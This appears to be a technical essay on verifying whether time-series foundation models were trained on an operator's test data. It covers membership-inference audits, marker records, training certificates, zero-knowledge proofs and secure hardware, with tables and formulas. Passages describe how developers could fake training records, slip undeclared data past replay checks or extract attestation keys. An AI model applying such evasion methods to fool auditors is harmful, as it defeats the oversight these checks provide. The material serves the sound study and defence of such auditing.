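$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

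Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, contaminated datasets flagged and clean datasets cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's loss before fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.528 |
| Relative loss drop alone | 0.055 | 0.522 |
| Loss compared with a reference model's (best of four) | 0.012 | 0.501 |
| TSFMAudit without reference models | 0.032 | 0.539 |
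| TSFMAudit with all four reference models | 0.125 | 0.603 |

The full method did best, but its MCC of 0.125 is very weak. If clean and contaminated datasets are equally common and both kinds of error are equally frequent, this means being right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Li and colleagues call the values modest. Results varied a lot between models. Adding one of the reference models raised the MCC for TiRex from about −0.02 to 0.27, but none of them improved the MCC for Kairos on average.

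*TSFMAudit* also reports a much higher MCC of 0.498, obtained by pooling the verdicts for all six models. That figure is misleading because the models differ so much in how many datasets they trained on. The labels mark 132 of the 137 datasets as contaminated for the first Moirai model and only 12 for TimesFM 2.0. A rule that ignored the data and called every dataset contaminated for Kairos and both Moirai models, and clean for the other three, would score about 0.77 on the published labels. The average of 0.125 is the relevant figure for an operator with one model and one dataset.

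The remaining 50 datasets come from TIME, a benchmark that Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) introduce in *It's TIME* to avoid the overlap with pretraining corpora that affects older benchmarks. They collected data from government portals, industrial and academic partners, open repositories and forecasting competitions, choosing datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. They then screened the series for errors and set 98 forecasting tasks with lengths that suit each application.

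Li and colleagues ran their audit on every combination of the six models and 50 datasets, without refitting. It classified 97.33% of the 300 pairs as clean and flagged the other eight. They assumed that all 300 were clean because Qiao and colleagues assembled the benchmark after the models' release. If that assumption holds, the audit raises few false alarms on new data. The test does not show that the audit can detect datasets a model was trained on, since a method that never flagged a dataset would have scored 100%.

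They also take the result as support for TIME's claim to be free of leakage. The same result can't establish both that the audit is reliable and that TIME is clean, because using it to test one requires already knowing the other. A dataset that is new to benchmarks may also have been on a public website for years before anyone collected it. The two papers share an author, Chenghao Liu.

### What a verdict is worth

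The following illustration uses assumed error rates. Suppose an audit has a sensitivity of 25% and a false-positive rate of 3%, and that before running it the operator thinks contamination is as likely as not. Out of 200 such datasets, 100 are contaminated and 100 are clean. The audit flags 25 of the contaminated ones and 3 of the clean ones, so a "contaminated" verdict is right 25 times in 28:

$$P(\text{contaminated} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{25}{25+3} \approx 89\%.$$

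It judges the other 172 datasets clean, but 75 of those are contaminated:

$$P(\text{contaminated} \mid \text{not flagged}) = \frac{75}{75+97} \approx 44\%.$$

A "contaminated" verdict therefore raises the probability from 50% to 89%, and a "clean" verdict lowers it only to 44%. The assumed rates are close to those implied by the published results. The audit flagged 2.7% of the TIME pairs. If the main experiment had the same false-positive rate, its balanced accuracy of 0.603 would correspond to a sensitivity of about 23%.

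The starting probability matters as much as the verdict.

| Probability before the audit | After "contaminated" | After "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 8% |
| 50% | 89% | 44% |
| 80% | 97% | 76% |

The 80% row might fit a popular public electricity dataset, and the 10% row might fit load data that the operator has never published in full. In both cases, the operator learns little from a "clean" verdict, even though it is hoping for one so that it can use last winter's data as a fair test. If the audit flags the dataset, the operator should stop using it as a test.

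### Results on tabular and language models

Researchers have reported much higher detection rates for other kinds of model, but under conditions that a grid operator would rarely meet.

A tabular foundation model takes a table of labelled rows, such as patients with known diagnoses, and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) presents the first dataset-inference method for such models. The auditor needs only an interface that lets them choose the inputs and returns the predicted probabilities. The method alters a table in 20 ways and combines the model's responses into 678 features. One alteration copies some of the rows to be predicted into the labelled examples, but with wrong labels. A model that learned the table in pretraining may still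 predict the correct labels.

Wahdany and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training table scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They also ran the method on a "blind" model that had trained on none of the tables. If the method also separates the two groups of tables using the blind model, the groups differ for reasons unrelated to training, and only the amount by which the original model's AUC exceeds the blind model's counts as evidence of training.

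| Audited model | Outside auditor | Blind | Auditor who knows other training tables | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.652 | 0.442 | 0.994 | 0.689 |
| TabDPT | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.695 | 0.611 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.539 | 0.497 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.542 | 0.560 |

The AUC of 0.994 was for an auditor who already has labelled examples of the developer's training tables, as a developer checking its own model for privacy leaks would. The operator has only data that it knows the model hasn't seen, so the figures for an outside auditor apply, and the best of those is 0.652. AUC also doesn't show how much a test detects at a low false-positive rate, which Carlini and colleagues argued is what matters.

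The type of training data affected detection most. When Wahdany and colleagues retrained nanoTabPFN on real tables instead of synthetic ones, the detection AUC rose to 0.92, while enlarging the model had little effect. They could even detect synthetic tables generated from the statistics of real ones. This suggests that the method responds partly to a dataset's overall statistics, so a TSFM trained on one utility's load data might also appear to have been trained on data from a very similar neighbouring utility. Many TSFMs are trained on a mixture of real and synthetic series, so detectability probably varies between models.

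Huang and colleagues' method needs even less access, using only the text that a fine-tuned language model produces. It prompts the model with nearly empty queries, collects about 2,000 outputs and measures how closely their vocabulary and meaning match the owner's data. They designed it to catch developers who try to hide the origin of stolen data by rewording it or passing it through a second model. Averaged over a range of thresholds that worked well, it detected 95.62% of cases with 4.38% false positives. It was also correct on a version of OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano that they had fine-tuned themselves.

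Those rates come from three pairs of datasets, and Huang and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same data. The comparisons were also fairly easy. In one pair, the stolen data was Delaware court judgments and the innocent alternative was Arizona court judgments, and the state's name was among the most distinctive words. Most importantly, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a single dataset of a few thousand examples, which shaped most of what the model wrote. In pretraining, one utility's load is only one of thousands of series that influence the model.

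*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three such methods on 25 language models under realistic conditions, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. The classic form of dataset inference compares the suspect data with a reference set that is certainly unseen and otherwise equivalent. With such a set, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. When the two sets differed in other ways, those differences registered as evidence of training. The second method generates a synthetic reference set and usually found nothing, because a benchmark contains too little text to generate a good one. The third tended to give high scores to both the training and test portions of a benchmark. The paper concludes that these tests cannot yet replace transparent records of the training data.

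*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that a mismatch between suspect and reference data as small as the ordinary variation between blog posts caused significant false positives. It also notes that a data owner could deliberately choose a mismatched reference set to accuse an innocent developer. Even an honest grid operator would have trouble finding a matched set. If the suspect data is from last winter, the natural reference is data from this winter, which had different weather, prices and solar capacity.

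### The argument that membership inference cannot prove training use

More data and better features might improve all of these methods. But Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that even improved methods could not prove a model was trained on a dataset, because nobody outside the developer can establish the false-positive rate.

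1. To prove that a developer used some data, the accuser must show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the developer had left that data out.
2. The false-positive rate is therefore a probability over possible models. It is the chance that a model trained in the same way on the same corpus, minus this data, would still trigger the test.
3. Measuring that chance takes models which are known not to have seen the data but are otherwise the same. An outsider knows neither the corpus nor the full training procedure, and could rarely afford to train a large model again.
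4. Tests on the one existing model cannot supply the missing rate.
5. The false-positive rate therefore has no known limit, and the test cannot serve as proof.

In symbols, for a test statistic $T$ computed from model $f$ and data $x$, a set $S$ of results that trigger an accusation, and a corpus $D_0$ that leaves out $x$,

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\big].$$

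The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, since researchers have proposed several substitutes. The most common is to run the test on other data that is certainly unseen and count the false alarms. This holds the model fixed and varies the data, whereas the false-alarm rate is defined by holding the data fixed and varying the model. Suppose that half of all models trained without the operator's load data would, by luck, forecast it extremely well, and that none of them would do so for any other utility. An auditor with one of these lucky models could test 100 other utilities, see no false alarms and report a rate of zero, even though the true rate for the operator's data is 50%.

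Another substitute is to compare data from just before the developer stopped collecting with data from just after. This reduces the difference between the two sets, but it works only for data from those few weeks, and the developer may have collected that source years earlier.

Some researchers propose that a dataset's owner keep unpublished alternatives, such as earlier drafts of an article, and test whether the model prefers the published version. Zhang and colleagues argue against this test with an imagined case in which J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have published a book about Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still prefer "Harry Potter", because that name appears all over the rest of the web.

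The audit by Li and colleagues is open to the same objection. They set their threshold on other, supposedly clean datasets, then checked it on TIME, which also consists of other datasets. Their reference models help to distinguish datasets that are easy to predict from those Chronos saw in training. But these models are small networks with random starting weights, which are not equivalent to a copy of Chronos trained without the dataset in question.

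I think the argument shows that these methods can't prove a model was trained on a dataset. That matters less to an auditor who only has to decide whether to rely on a test dataset, because they can act on a 70% probability of contamination by finding another test. But the 89% in the illustration depends on a false-positive rate of 3%. If the true rate were 10%, a "contaminated" verdict would have only a 71% chance of being correct. The Harry Potter objection also has different consequences for time series. A model trained on a neighbouring utility's load during the same storm could appear to have been trained on the operator's load when it hadn't. This would be a false accusation in a copyright claim but a useful warning for the operator, because indirect leakage also makes last winter an unfair test.

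A finding that a model was not trained on a dataset is reassuring only if the test has high sensitivity, and measuring sensitivity requires similar models known to have been trained on that dataset. Records that the developer keeps during training avoid this problem and the corresponding one for positive findings.

### Marker records

Zhang and colleagues accept one kind of membership test as sound. Before publishing a dataset, the owner picks a marker at random from a large set $\mathcal{X}$ of equally suitable candidates, such as a nine-digit number hidden in a web page, and inserts it. Later the owner measures the model's loss on every candidate and ranks them. If the real marker is among the $k$ candidates with the lowest loss, the owner concludes that the developer trained on the data. The false-positive rate then has a firm limit:

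$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

If the developer did not use the data, the model is independent of the owner's random choice. For any model, only $k$ candidates can rank in the top $k$, so a randomly chosen one ranks there with probability at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. With 1,000 candidates and $k = 10$, the limit is 1%. The test does not require training a second model, because the randomness comes from the owner's choice rather than from training. The choice must be random, and the marker must be meaningless enough that nobody quotes or discusses it elsewhere.

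This answers the objection about false positives but does not guarantee sensitivity. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) looked for hashes (random-looking strings) already present in the training data of the language model BLOOM-176B. They could robustly detect a hash only if it had occurred at least 90 times. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) reports reliable detection with a guaranteed false-positive rate, even when the developer used only part of the dataset or lightly edited the text, but its experiments cover fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

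The owner also has to insert the marker before the developer collects the data, so this method is too late for most models now on sale, and a developer can filter out strange strings. Rossi and colleagues avoid both problems by using random strings that are already in ordinary text, such as hashes and shortened web addresses. Because they know how each type is generated, they can produce 127 equally likely alternatives for every real string. With 100 real strings per dataset, their test identified all 31 training sets that they tried on four open language models, and raised no false alarm on seven datasets that the models had not been trained on. The alternatives must match the format of the real strings exactly, because false positives appeared when they differed in details such as upper and lower case. Rossi and colleagues treat a negative result as inconclusive.

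Load data contains no hashes, but the grid operator could add one of 1,000 random patterns, each only a few megawatts high, to the load figures it publishes, and later check whether a model forecasts the added pattern better than the other 999. The guarantee on false positives would still hold. Detection is much less certain, because averaging half-hourly readings into hourly ones would remove part of the pattern, and a model trained to forecast the typical course of a series would probably not retain small random deviations. Repeating the same pattern every day might help, but the published data would be slightly wrong.

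The nearest existing work for this sector, *Deep-Learning-based Frequency-Domain Watermarking for Energy System Time Series Data Asset Protection* (2025), hides a mark in energy data that survives deliberate alteration. Reading the mark requires the suspect dataset itself, so the method can show that a company holds a copy of the operator's data, but not that a forecasting model learned from it.

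## Proving how a model was trained

Training attestation is evidence a developer produces during training so that an outsider can later check which data and steps produced the weights. The outsider then has a record of the training run and must establish that it is genuine, rather than looking for traces of a dataset in the finished model, as in a membership test.

The grid operator would want to know both that the developer used the data it declared and that it used no other data, such as the operator's own load from last winter. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) treat these as separate problems in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. They propose a public trust that licenses training data to AI developers, who promise to use no other data. The trust could check that a developer used the licensed data by hiding secret input-output pairs in it and later querying the model for them. But a developer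 that also trained on its own data could still pass this check.

Ruling out other data is harder than showing that a developer used a particular dataset, which takes only one reliable trace. The auditor has to account for every change to the weights, from their starting values to the released file. If a run has 100,000 steps and the auditor can confirm 99,999 of them, the developer could still have used the operator's load data in the remaining one. The auditor also has to check the starting values, because a developer could train on private data first and present the result as a random starting point.

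### Saved checkpoints and a committed seed

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 as a way for developers to support a claim to own a model. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals, and lists the data and settings used between them. As Chan and colleagues describe the procedure, the auditor then:

1. tests whether the starting weights look random
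2. selects some pairs of consecutive checkpoints
3. retrains from the earlier checkpoint on the listed data
4. rejects the record if the result is too far from the later checkpoint.

The auditor has to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. Retraining every interval would take as much computation as the original run, so Jia and colleagues suggested checking only the intervals in which the weights changed most. Their method had no formal guarantee, and other researchers soon found ways to fake a record. A developer could choose "random" starting weights close to the final ones, design data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, or join the start of one run to the end of another.

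*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) set a stricter goal called proof-of-training-data. It should prevent a developer from passing off one dataset as another with any feasible amount of computing, whereas proof-of-learning only had to stop cheats that took less computing than the original training.

They addressed faked starting points and designed data with a committed random seed. The developer hashes each training record $d_1, \dots, d_a$, joins the hashes to a number of its own choice, $s_{\text{rand}}$, and hashes the result:

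$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big).$$

The seed $s$ determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one record produces a different seed and an unrelated order. A developer that has trained on one dataset therefore can't search for another whose prescribed order fits the saved checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues also found that language models temporarily overfit to recent data. For a record $d$ and weights $W$, they measured memorisation as the average loss on validation data $D_v$ minus the loss on the record:

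$$M(d, W) = \text{mean}_{d' \in D_v}\, L(d', W) - L(d, W).$$

Suppose the validation loss stays at 3.2, and the loss on one training example is 3.2 before the model trains on it, 3.0 at the next checkpoint and 3.1 some checkpoints later. Memorisation, the validation loss minus the loss on the example, rises from 0 to 0.2 and then falls to 0.1. If the peak comes at a different checkpoint from the one the developer's training record implies, or there is no peak, the record is suspect. The auditor can run this test on 1% of the data, and the new checks together take about 1.3% as much compute as the training run. On GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, they detected joined runs, invented checkpoints and the omission of as little as 5% of the declared data in a segment.

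These tests don't reveal added data, because an auditor can't measure memorisation of records it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more text from the same source to one segment of training, or 5% from a different source, the memorisation results did not change. Retraining the segment did reveal the addition, and an unusually large change in the weights could suggest which segment to retrain. They concede that a modest addition within a few segments would go undetected. The auditor also needs access to the data, weights and code, and hardware capable of repeating parts of the run.

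### How Training Witnesses records a run

*Training Witnesses*, which Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, describes a system that covers every training step instead of occasional checkpoints. Saving all the weights at each step would be too slow, so the system saves short fingerprints of them.

The protocol has three parties. The trainer is the developer's training program. The prover is a program on the same machine that writes the record, called a certificate. The verifier is anyone who checks the certificate later. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer is dishonest and controls the training script, the data, the memory and the storage. The verifier trusts only one component on the developer's machine, an attestation program inside the prover.

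Before training starts, the prover records a hash of the starting weights and a hash of the compiled code for one training step. It also measures the size of that code, because a developer could otherwise hide a dataset inside it. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The prover fingerprints the current weights, the batch of data and the optimiser state, which is the set of running values that the training algorithm carries from step to step.
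2. The trainer computes the update, and the prover fingerprints the new weights and optimiser state.
3. The attestation program derives a random number from everything recorded so far and uses it to decide whether to replay the step. In the main tests it replayed 1% of steps.
4. If it selects the step, the prover runs the declared code again on the same inputs and compares the results.
5. The attestation program signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous record, and replaces the signing key.

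The developer learns whether a step will be replayed only after committing to its result, so it can't cheat only on steps that won't be replayed. The hashes link the records into a chain, so changing or deleting an early record breaks every later link. The verifier also checks that the fingerprint at the end of each step matches the one at the start of the next.

The prover fingerprints the weights with a projection, multiplying each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed matrix $Q$ with fewer columns to get a much smaller matrix, $\theta Q$. In the simplest case there are two weights and $Q$ is the single column (0.6, 0.8), so the fingerprint is $0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2$. Changing only one weight changes the fingerprint, so to hide a change an attacker would have to alter both in exactly the right proportion, for example by raising $w_1$ by 0.8 and lowering $w_2$ by 0.6. If $Q$ has $l$ columns, a hidden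 change has to alter at least $l+1$ weights in the same row of the matrix. The verifier can compute the same projection from the released weights to check them against the certificate.

The prover fingerprints the data in two ways. A cryptographic hash fixes the contents of the whole batch. A faster rolling hash covers every run of $L$ consecutive tokens, the units in which a language model reads text. For tokens $x_r, \dots, x_{r+L-1}$, a fixed base $b$ and a large prime $q$, it is

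$$F_r = x_r b^{L-1} + x_{r+1} b^{L-2} + \cdots + x_{r+L-1} \bmod q.$$

A verifier can hash a test record in the same way and look for a match in the certificate. The verifier needs the fingerprints of the training data but not the data itself, so the system can certify that a test record was absent when the developer has released only the weights. The grid operator could run the search without sending last winter's load data to the developer.

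The search finds only exact matches, so it would miss rescaled or averaged copies of the load. Liu and Sharma tested only language models. A developer of a time-series foundation model (TSFM) would have to decide which form of each series to hash, and the operator would have to search for every likely version of its own data.

### How many false steps replay would catch

Suppose the prover replays each step with probability $p$ and a replay always exposes a false step. If the developer falsifies $k$ steps, the chance that all of them escape is

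$$P(\text{escape}) = (1-p)^k.$$

| False steps | Chance that all escape when 1% of steps are replayed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

Replay is therefore good at catching sustained cheating but poor at catching a single false step. To reduce a single false step's chance of going undetected to 5%, the prover would have to replay 95% of the run, nearly doubling the computation.

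A developer could fit all of last winter's hourly load into one undeclared training step. The data is only about 2,200 values, slightly more than the 2,048 that Timestral used as history in its speed tests, and a step normally processes many such histories at once. One step would probably improve the model's score on that winter only slightly, so a developer who wanted a large improvement would have to repeat the data many times. If the overlap were accidental, the developer would have declared the batch honestly, and the operator's search could find it.

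These odds apply when the developer declares one batch and trains on another. The projection does not improve them, because each step still starts from the weights the previous step produced, and only a replay would show that the update came from the wrong data. The projection does help detect cheating outside the declared steps. If the developer adds an undeclared update between steps 500 and 501, or releases different weights from the ones it trained, the fingerprints normally stop matching, and the verifier can see this without a replay.

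An attacker who knows $Q$ could try to design a change that leaves the projection the same. The formal guarantee against this is very weak. If a hidden change has to alter at least $G$ of the model's $N$ weights, the proof limits the chance of escape at one step only to about

$$1 - p\,\frac{G}{N}.$$

With $p = 0.01$, $G = 1{,}000$ and a billion weights, the limit is 99.999999%. It is so high because a replay directly compares just one randomly chosen weight. This is a worst case, but a developer who trains on undeclared data will usually also change the optimiser state, which a replay compares in full. Liu and Sharma also tried such an attack on a model with 100 million parameters. They trained it to change its output on chosen text while trying to keep its normal output and the projection the same, but the projection exposed every attempt they report.

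### Test results and what the verifier has to trust

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of steps replayed, it almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The detection rates closely matched the theory. Choi and colleagues' earlier method could not reliably detect additions.

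Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Many TSFMs are smaller, so this overhead is probably not a good reason for their developers to refuse. The measurements come from two GPUs and 100 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a normal pretraining run, and the overhead on thousands of GPUs is unknown.

The main weakness is the attestation program. In the formal version of the protocol, it produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. Producing this proof would be slow, so the working version relies on obfuscation, which scrambles the program to stop the developer from extracting its keys or altering its behaviour. A developer who extracted the keys could sign a convincing certificate for a run that never took place. Liu and Sharma assume this can't happen, but they do not claim that the program is fully secure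 and did not commission a full professional audit. They asked the language model Kimi K3 to forge a certificate, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. That is weak evidence that the program would withstand a developer with months to spend and a commercial reason to cheat.

The verifier also needs the starting weights and optimiser state, but the certificate does not prove where they came from. If a developer starts from a model it has already trained, the certificate covers only the later training.

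### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about private information without revealing that information. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to show that a developer correctly trained a particular model on a particular dataset. The developer first publishes commitments, which are fingerprints that fix the contents of the model and the dataset. The auditor must trust the cryptography and the proof software, but doesn't have to trust any program on the developer's machine or any chip maker. If the proof covers every step, even a single false step has a negligible chance of going undetected.

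Proving how a model was trained is difficult because it takes so much time and memory. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and it uses a kind of exact arithmetic that AI chips handle slowly. Proving one step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on a single GPU only because the software works through the model one layer at a time.

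Those figures are for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. At 200 seconds each, 100,000 such steps would take about 230 days to prove on one GPU, and steps of full pretraining would take longer. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports shorter proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, and less than 0.2 seconds to check the final proof, but also only for LoRA.

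Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model, so *zkLLMPoT* proves a test score instead. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test data, so it can't tune them to the test. The developer then proves the model's score. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This could help an operator that rents a model with secret weights, although the operator would have to show the developer its test data. The proof supports a claim about the model's behaviour but shows nothing about its training data.

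Others think proofs of pretraining could become affordable. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimated that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, against an earlier estimate of about 500,000 times the original cost. The developer would commit to intermediate results throughout the run, an independent device would record the traffic between machines, and the developer would later prove randomly chosen parts of the calculation. The saving comes from sampling, so, as with replay, the chance of catching an error depends on how much of the calculation it affects. Checking 4,605 random entries of a result is almost certain to catch an error that affects 1% of them, but would usually miss an error in one entry out of millions. The researchers expect a working version to take about 36 months and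 list 13 open problems. They have not measured the full system at scale, and they consider proving the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights at each step, the riskiest part of the design.

### Secure hardware

Some processors provide a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a measurement of the loaded software. An auditor can check the signature against the chip maker's keys to confirm which program started, but not which data it read. To attest to the training data, the program would also have to hash each batch as it arrived and include the hashes in a signed record.

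The slowdown from training in secure mode has shrunk quickly. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average in secure mode. One language model, GPT-2-XL, still took about three times as long to train after tuning. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured only 10% to 13% more time on eight newer GPUs, or 24% with a lower-precision number format. Nearly all of the extra time is spent encrypting traffic between GPUs. They used a single machine, and note that secure mode blocks the fastest route for data between machines, so a large training run might slow down more. They also assumed that the hardware was secure.

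That security depends on who has physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that extract secrets through a small device placed between a memory module and its socket. It notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack. But the developer has the most to gain from a false attestation and may own the machines. *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes attestation for large generative models, assumes the Intel and NVIDIA hardware is trustworthy and does not cover physical attacks. An auditor should therefore give more weight to an attestation from a cloud company's data centre, where the developer has no physical access, than to one from the developer's own building.

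Hardware and replay can also be combined. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider fine-tunes on ordinary GPUs and records hashes as it goes, and a secure processor later recomputes a sample of the work. *Training Witnesses* is similar but uses an obfuscated program instead of a secure processor.

| Method | Reported cost | Largest test | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
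| *Training Witnesses* | Up to 1.19 times the running time | Pretraining steps, 2.02 billion parameters, two GPUs | An obfuscated program on the developer's machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | About 1,000 times the running time | Single LoRA steps, 13 billion parameters | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Secure hardware | 1.10 to 1.13 times the running time, more at low precision | Training steps, about 43 billion parameters, eight GPUs | The chip makers and whoever guards the machine |

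A TSFM developer planning its next model could probably afford either the method in *Training Witnesses* or secure hardware. A zero-knowledge proof would need the least trust, but nobody has produced one for pretraining a large model.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

Most of these methods have to run during training, so they can't certify the models the grid operator can buy today. Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests are a partial exception. They ran them on Pythia, a family of language models whose developer had published its checkpoints and the exact order of its data. A TSFM developer that kept its checkpoints and data order could let an auditor run the same tests now, though the auditor would have less protection against a faked record if the developer hadn't committed to a seed beforehand. Liang and colleagues' method also works on finished models, but only for test scores.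 Otherwise, the operator's best option is to ask for a certificate with the next version.

A certificate covers the data from the moment it enters training. If a faulty meter recorded 4,800 MW as 480 MW, the certificate would correctly show that the model trained on 480. It would be equally valid if the developer had deleted a storm's peaks as outliers. The proof that Akgül and colleagues describe includes a list of sources and processing steps. The list stops the developer from changing its account later, but does not make the account true. A certificate also does not show that the corpus contained enough severe winters to represent the operator's conditions. Planted records would pass every check if they were in the declared data, because the developer did train on them.

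The operator also has to know what to search for. Even if the certificate is sound, searching it for the operator's own readings would not reveal indirect leakage, such as a neighbouring utility's load from the same storm.

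## Test data that is independent of pretraining

An operator that can't find out what is in a model's corpus can look for test data that the corpus could not have affected. A test series can depend on the corpus in three ways:

- direct leakage, where the corpus contained the test data or a transformed copy of it
- indirect leakage, where the corpus contained other series from the test period that the same events moved
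- domain familiarity, where the corpus contained earlier data from the same kind of source, but nothing from the test period

A simple model of electricity load shows why the difference matters. Let the load in hour $t$ be

$$x_t = s_t + b\,u_t + e_t.$$

Here $s_t$ is the regular pattern that similar series share, such as the daily cycle. $u_t$ is an unexpected event that moves many series at once, such as a storm, and $b$ is how strongly this load responds to it. The rest, $e_t$, is variation specific to this series. Direct leakage can reveal all three parts for the test period, and indirect leakage can reveal $u_t$. The model learns only about $s_t$ from familiarity. When the operator forecasts tomorrow's load, nobody knows tomorrow's $u_t$ or $e_t$, so any accuracy that came from leakage disappears, but knowledge of $s_t$ stays useful as long as the pattern lasts.

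| Test data | Direct leakage | Indirect leakage | Domain familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data from a source missing from the developer's list | Removed if the list is complete | Remains | Reduced if the source is of a new kind |
| Data from after the model's release | Removed | Removed | Remains |
| Outcomes that did not exist when the forecasts were recorded | Removed | Removed | Remains |
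| Data from after release, in a domain absent from the corpus | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Simulated series | Removed | Removed | Remains if the corpus held similar simulations |

Some benchmarks, such as *TempusBench*, use datasets that no known pretraining corpus contains. This guards against direct leakage, but a previously unused dataset from 2020 still reflects the pandemic, as do many corpora. The protection also ends when a developer adds the benchmark to its next corpus.

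Simulated test series, which seem to avoid both problems, may also resemble a model's pretraining data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) uses simulation to compare Google's TimesFM-3 with classical models. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes training the first TimesFM partly on 3 million synthetic series, built from standard statistical processes, sine waves, trends and steps. TimesFM-3's corpus also includes synthetic series, so a test on series from similar formulas could overstate its performance.

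### Learning about a crash from another market

Meyer and colleagues illustrate indirect leakage with two stock indices, the German DAX and the American S&P 500. Suppose a developer trains a model on the DAX through the COVID-19 crash of early 2020, and a tester uses it to forecast the S&P 500 over the same weeks. The training data didn't include the S&P 500, but the DAX data showed the shape of the same crash. The model could therefore forecast the fall well without being able to predict the next one.

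One experiment compared two versions of a small transformer, trained from scratch on nearly identical collections of data. Both collections contained cash-machine withdrawals, tourism figures and seven stock indices, but the stock data stopped in December 2019 in one and ran through December 2020 in the other. Neither included the S&P 500, which the models were then tested on predicting. Up to 1 May 2020, the model with the later data had an average error of about 190 index points, against 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten training runs. After that date, the average errors were almost equal. The seven indices made up only about 1,600 of more than 205,000 training values, so a small amount of data overlapping the test period was enough to lower the error.

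One of the seven indices was the Dow Jones, whose 30 companies are almost all in the S&P 500 too, so part of the advantage may have come from a near-copy of the S&P 500. Using only foreign indices would be a cleaner test.

Meyer and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz with public transport in Madrid. The researchers kept metro ridership out of training and used it as the test. When the bus, road and train series used for training stopped before the test period, the average error was 439. When those series continued through the test period, the error fell by 43%, to 248. Nearly all the training series were closely related to the metro, so this reduction is probably near the upper end of the effect. The size of the effect for a released TSFM is unknown.

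Electricity load depends on weather, so a corpus that excludes every load series from last winter may still reveal information about that winter's load if it contains temperatures from the same towns. Developers also disagree about whether hourly and daily versions of one series count as separate data. An operator that reads "we removed overlapping data" should therefore ask how the developer defined overlap.

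### How much direct leakage raises scores

*GIFT-Eval* (2024) provides the most detailed evidence on direct leakage. It compares the original release of the time series foundation model Moirai, whose training corpus included a small part of the test data (about 0.1%, according to Meyer and colleagues), with a version trained for the paper on a new corpus that does not overlap with the benchmark. The comparison uses mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which averages the size of each error as a percentage of the actual value.

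Meyer and colleagues calculated that the version with leakage had a MAPE 8 percentage points lower on short forecasts, 15 points lower on medium ones and 29 points lower on long ones. The gap also grew with model size, from 4 points for the small model to 13 for the base model and 34 for the large one. Larger models can memorise more, so one would expect this pattern if leakage were the cause.

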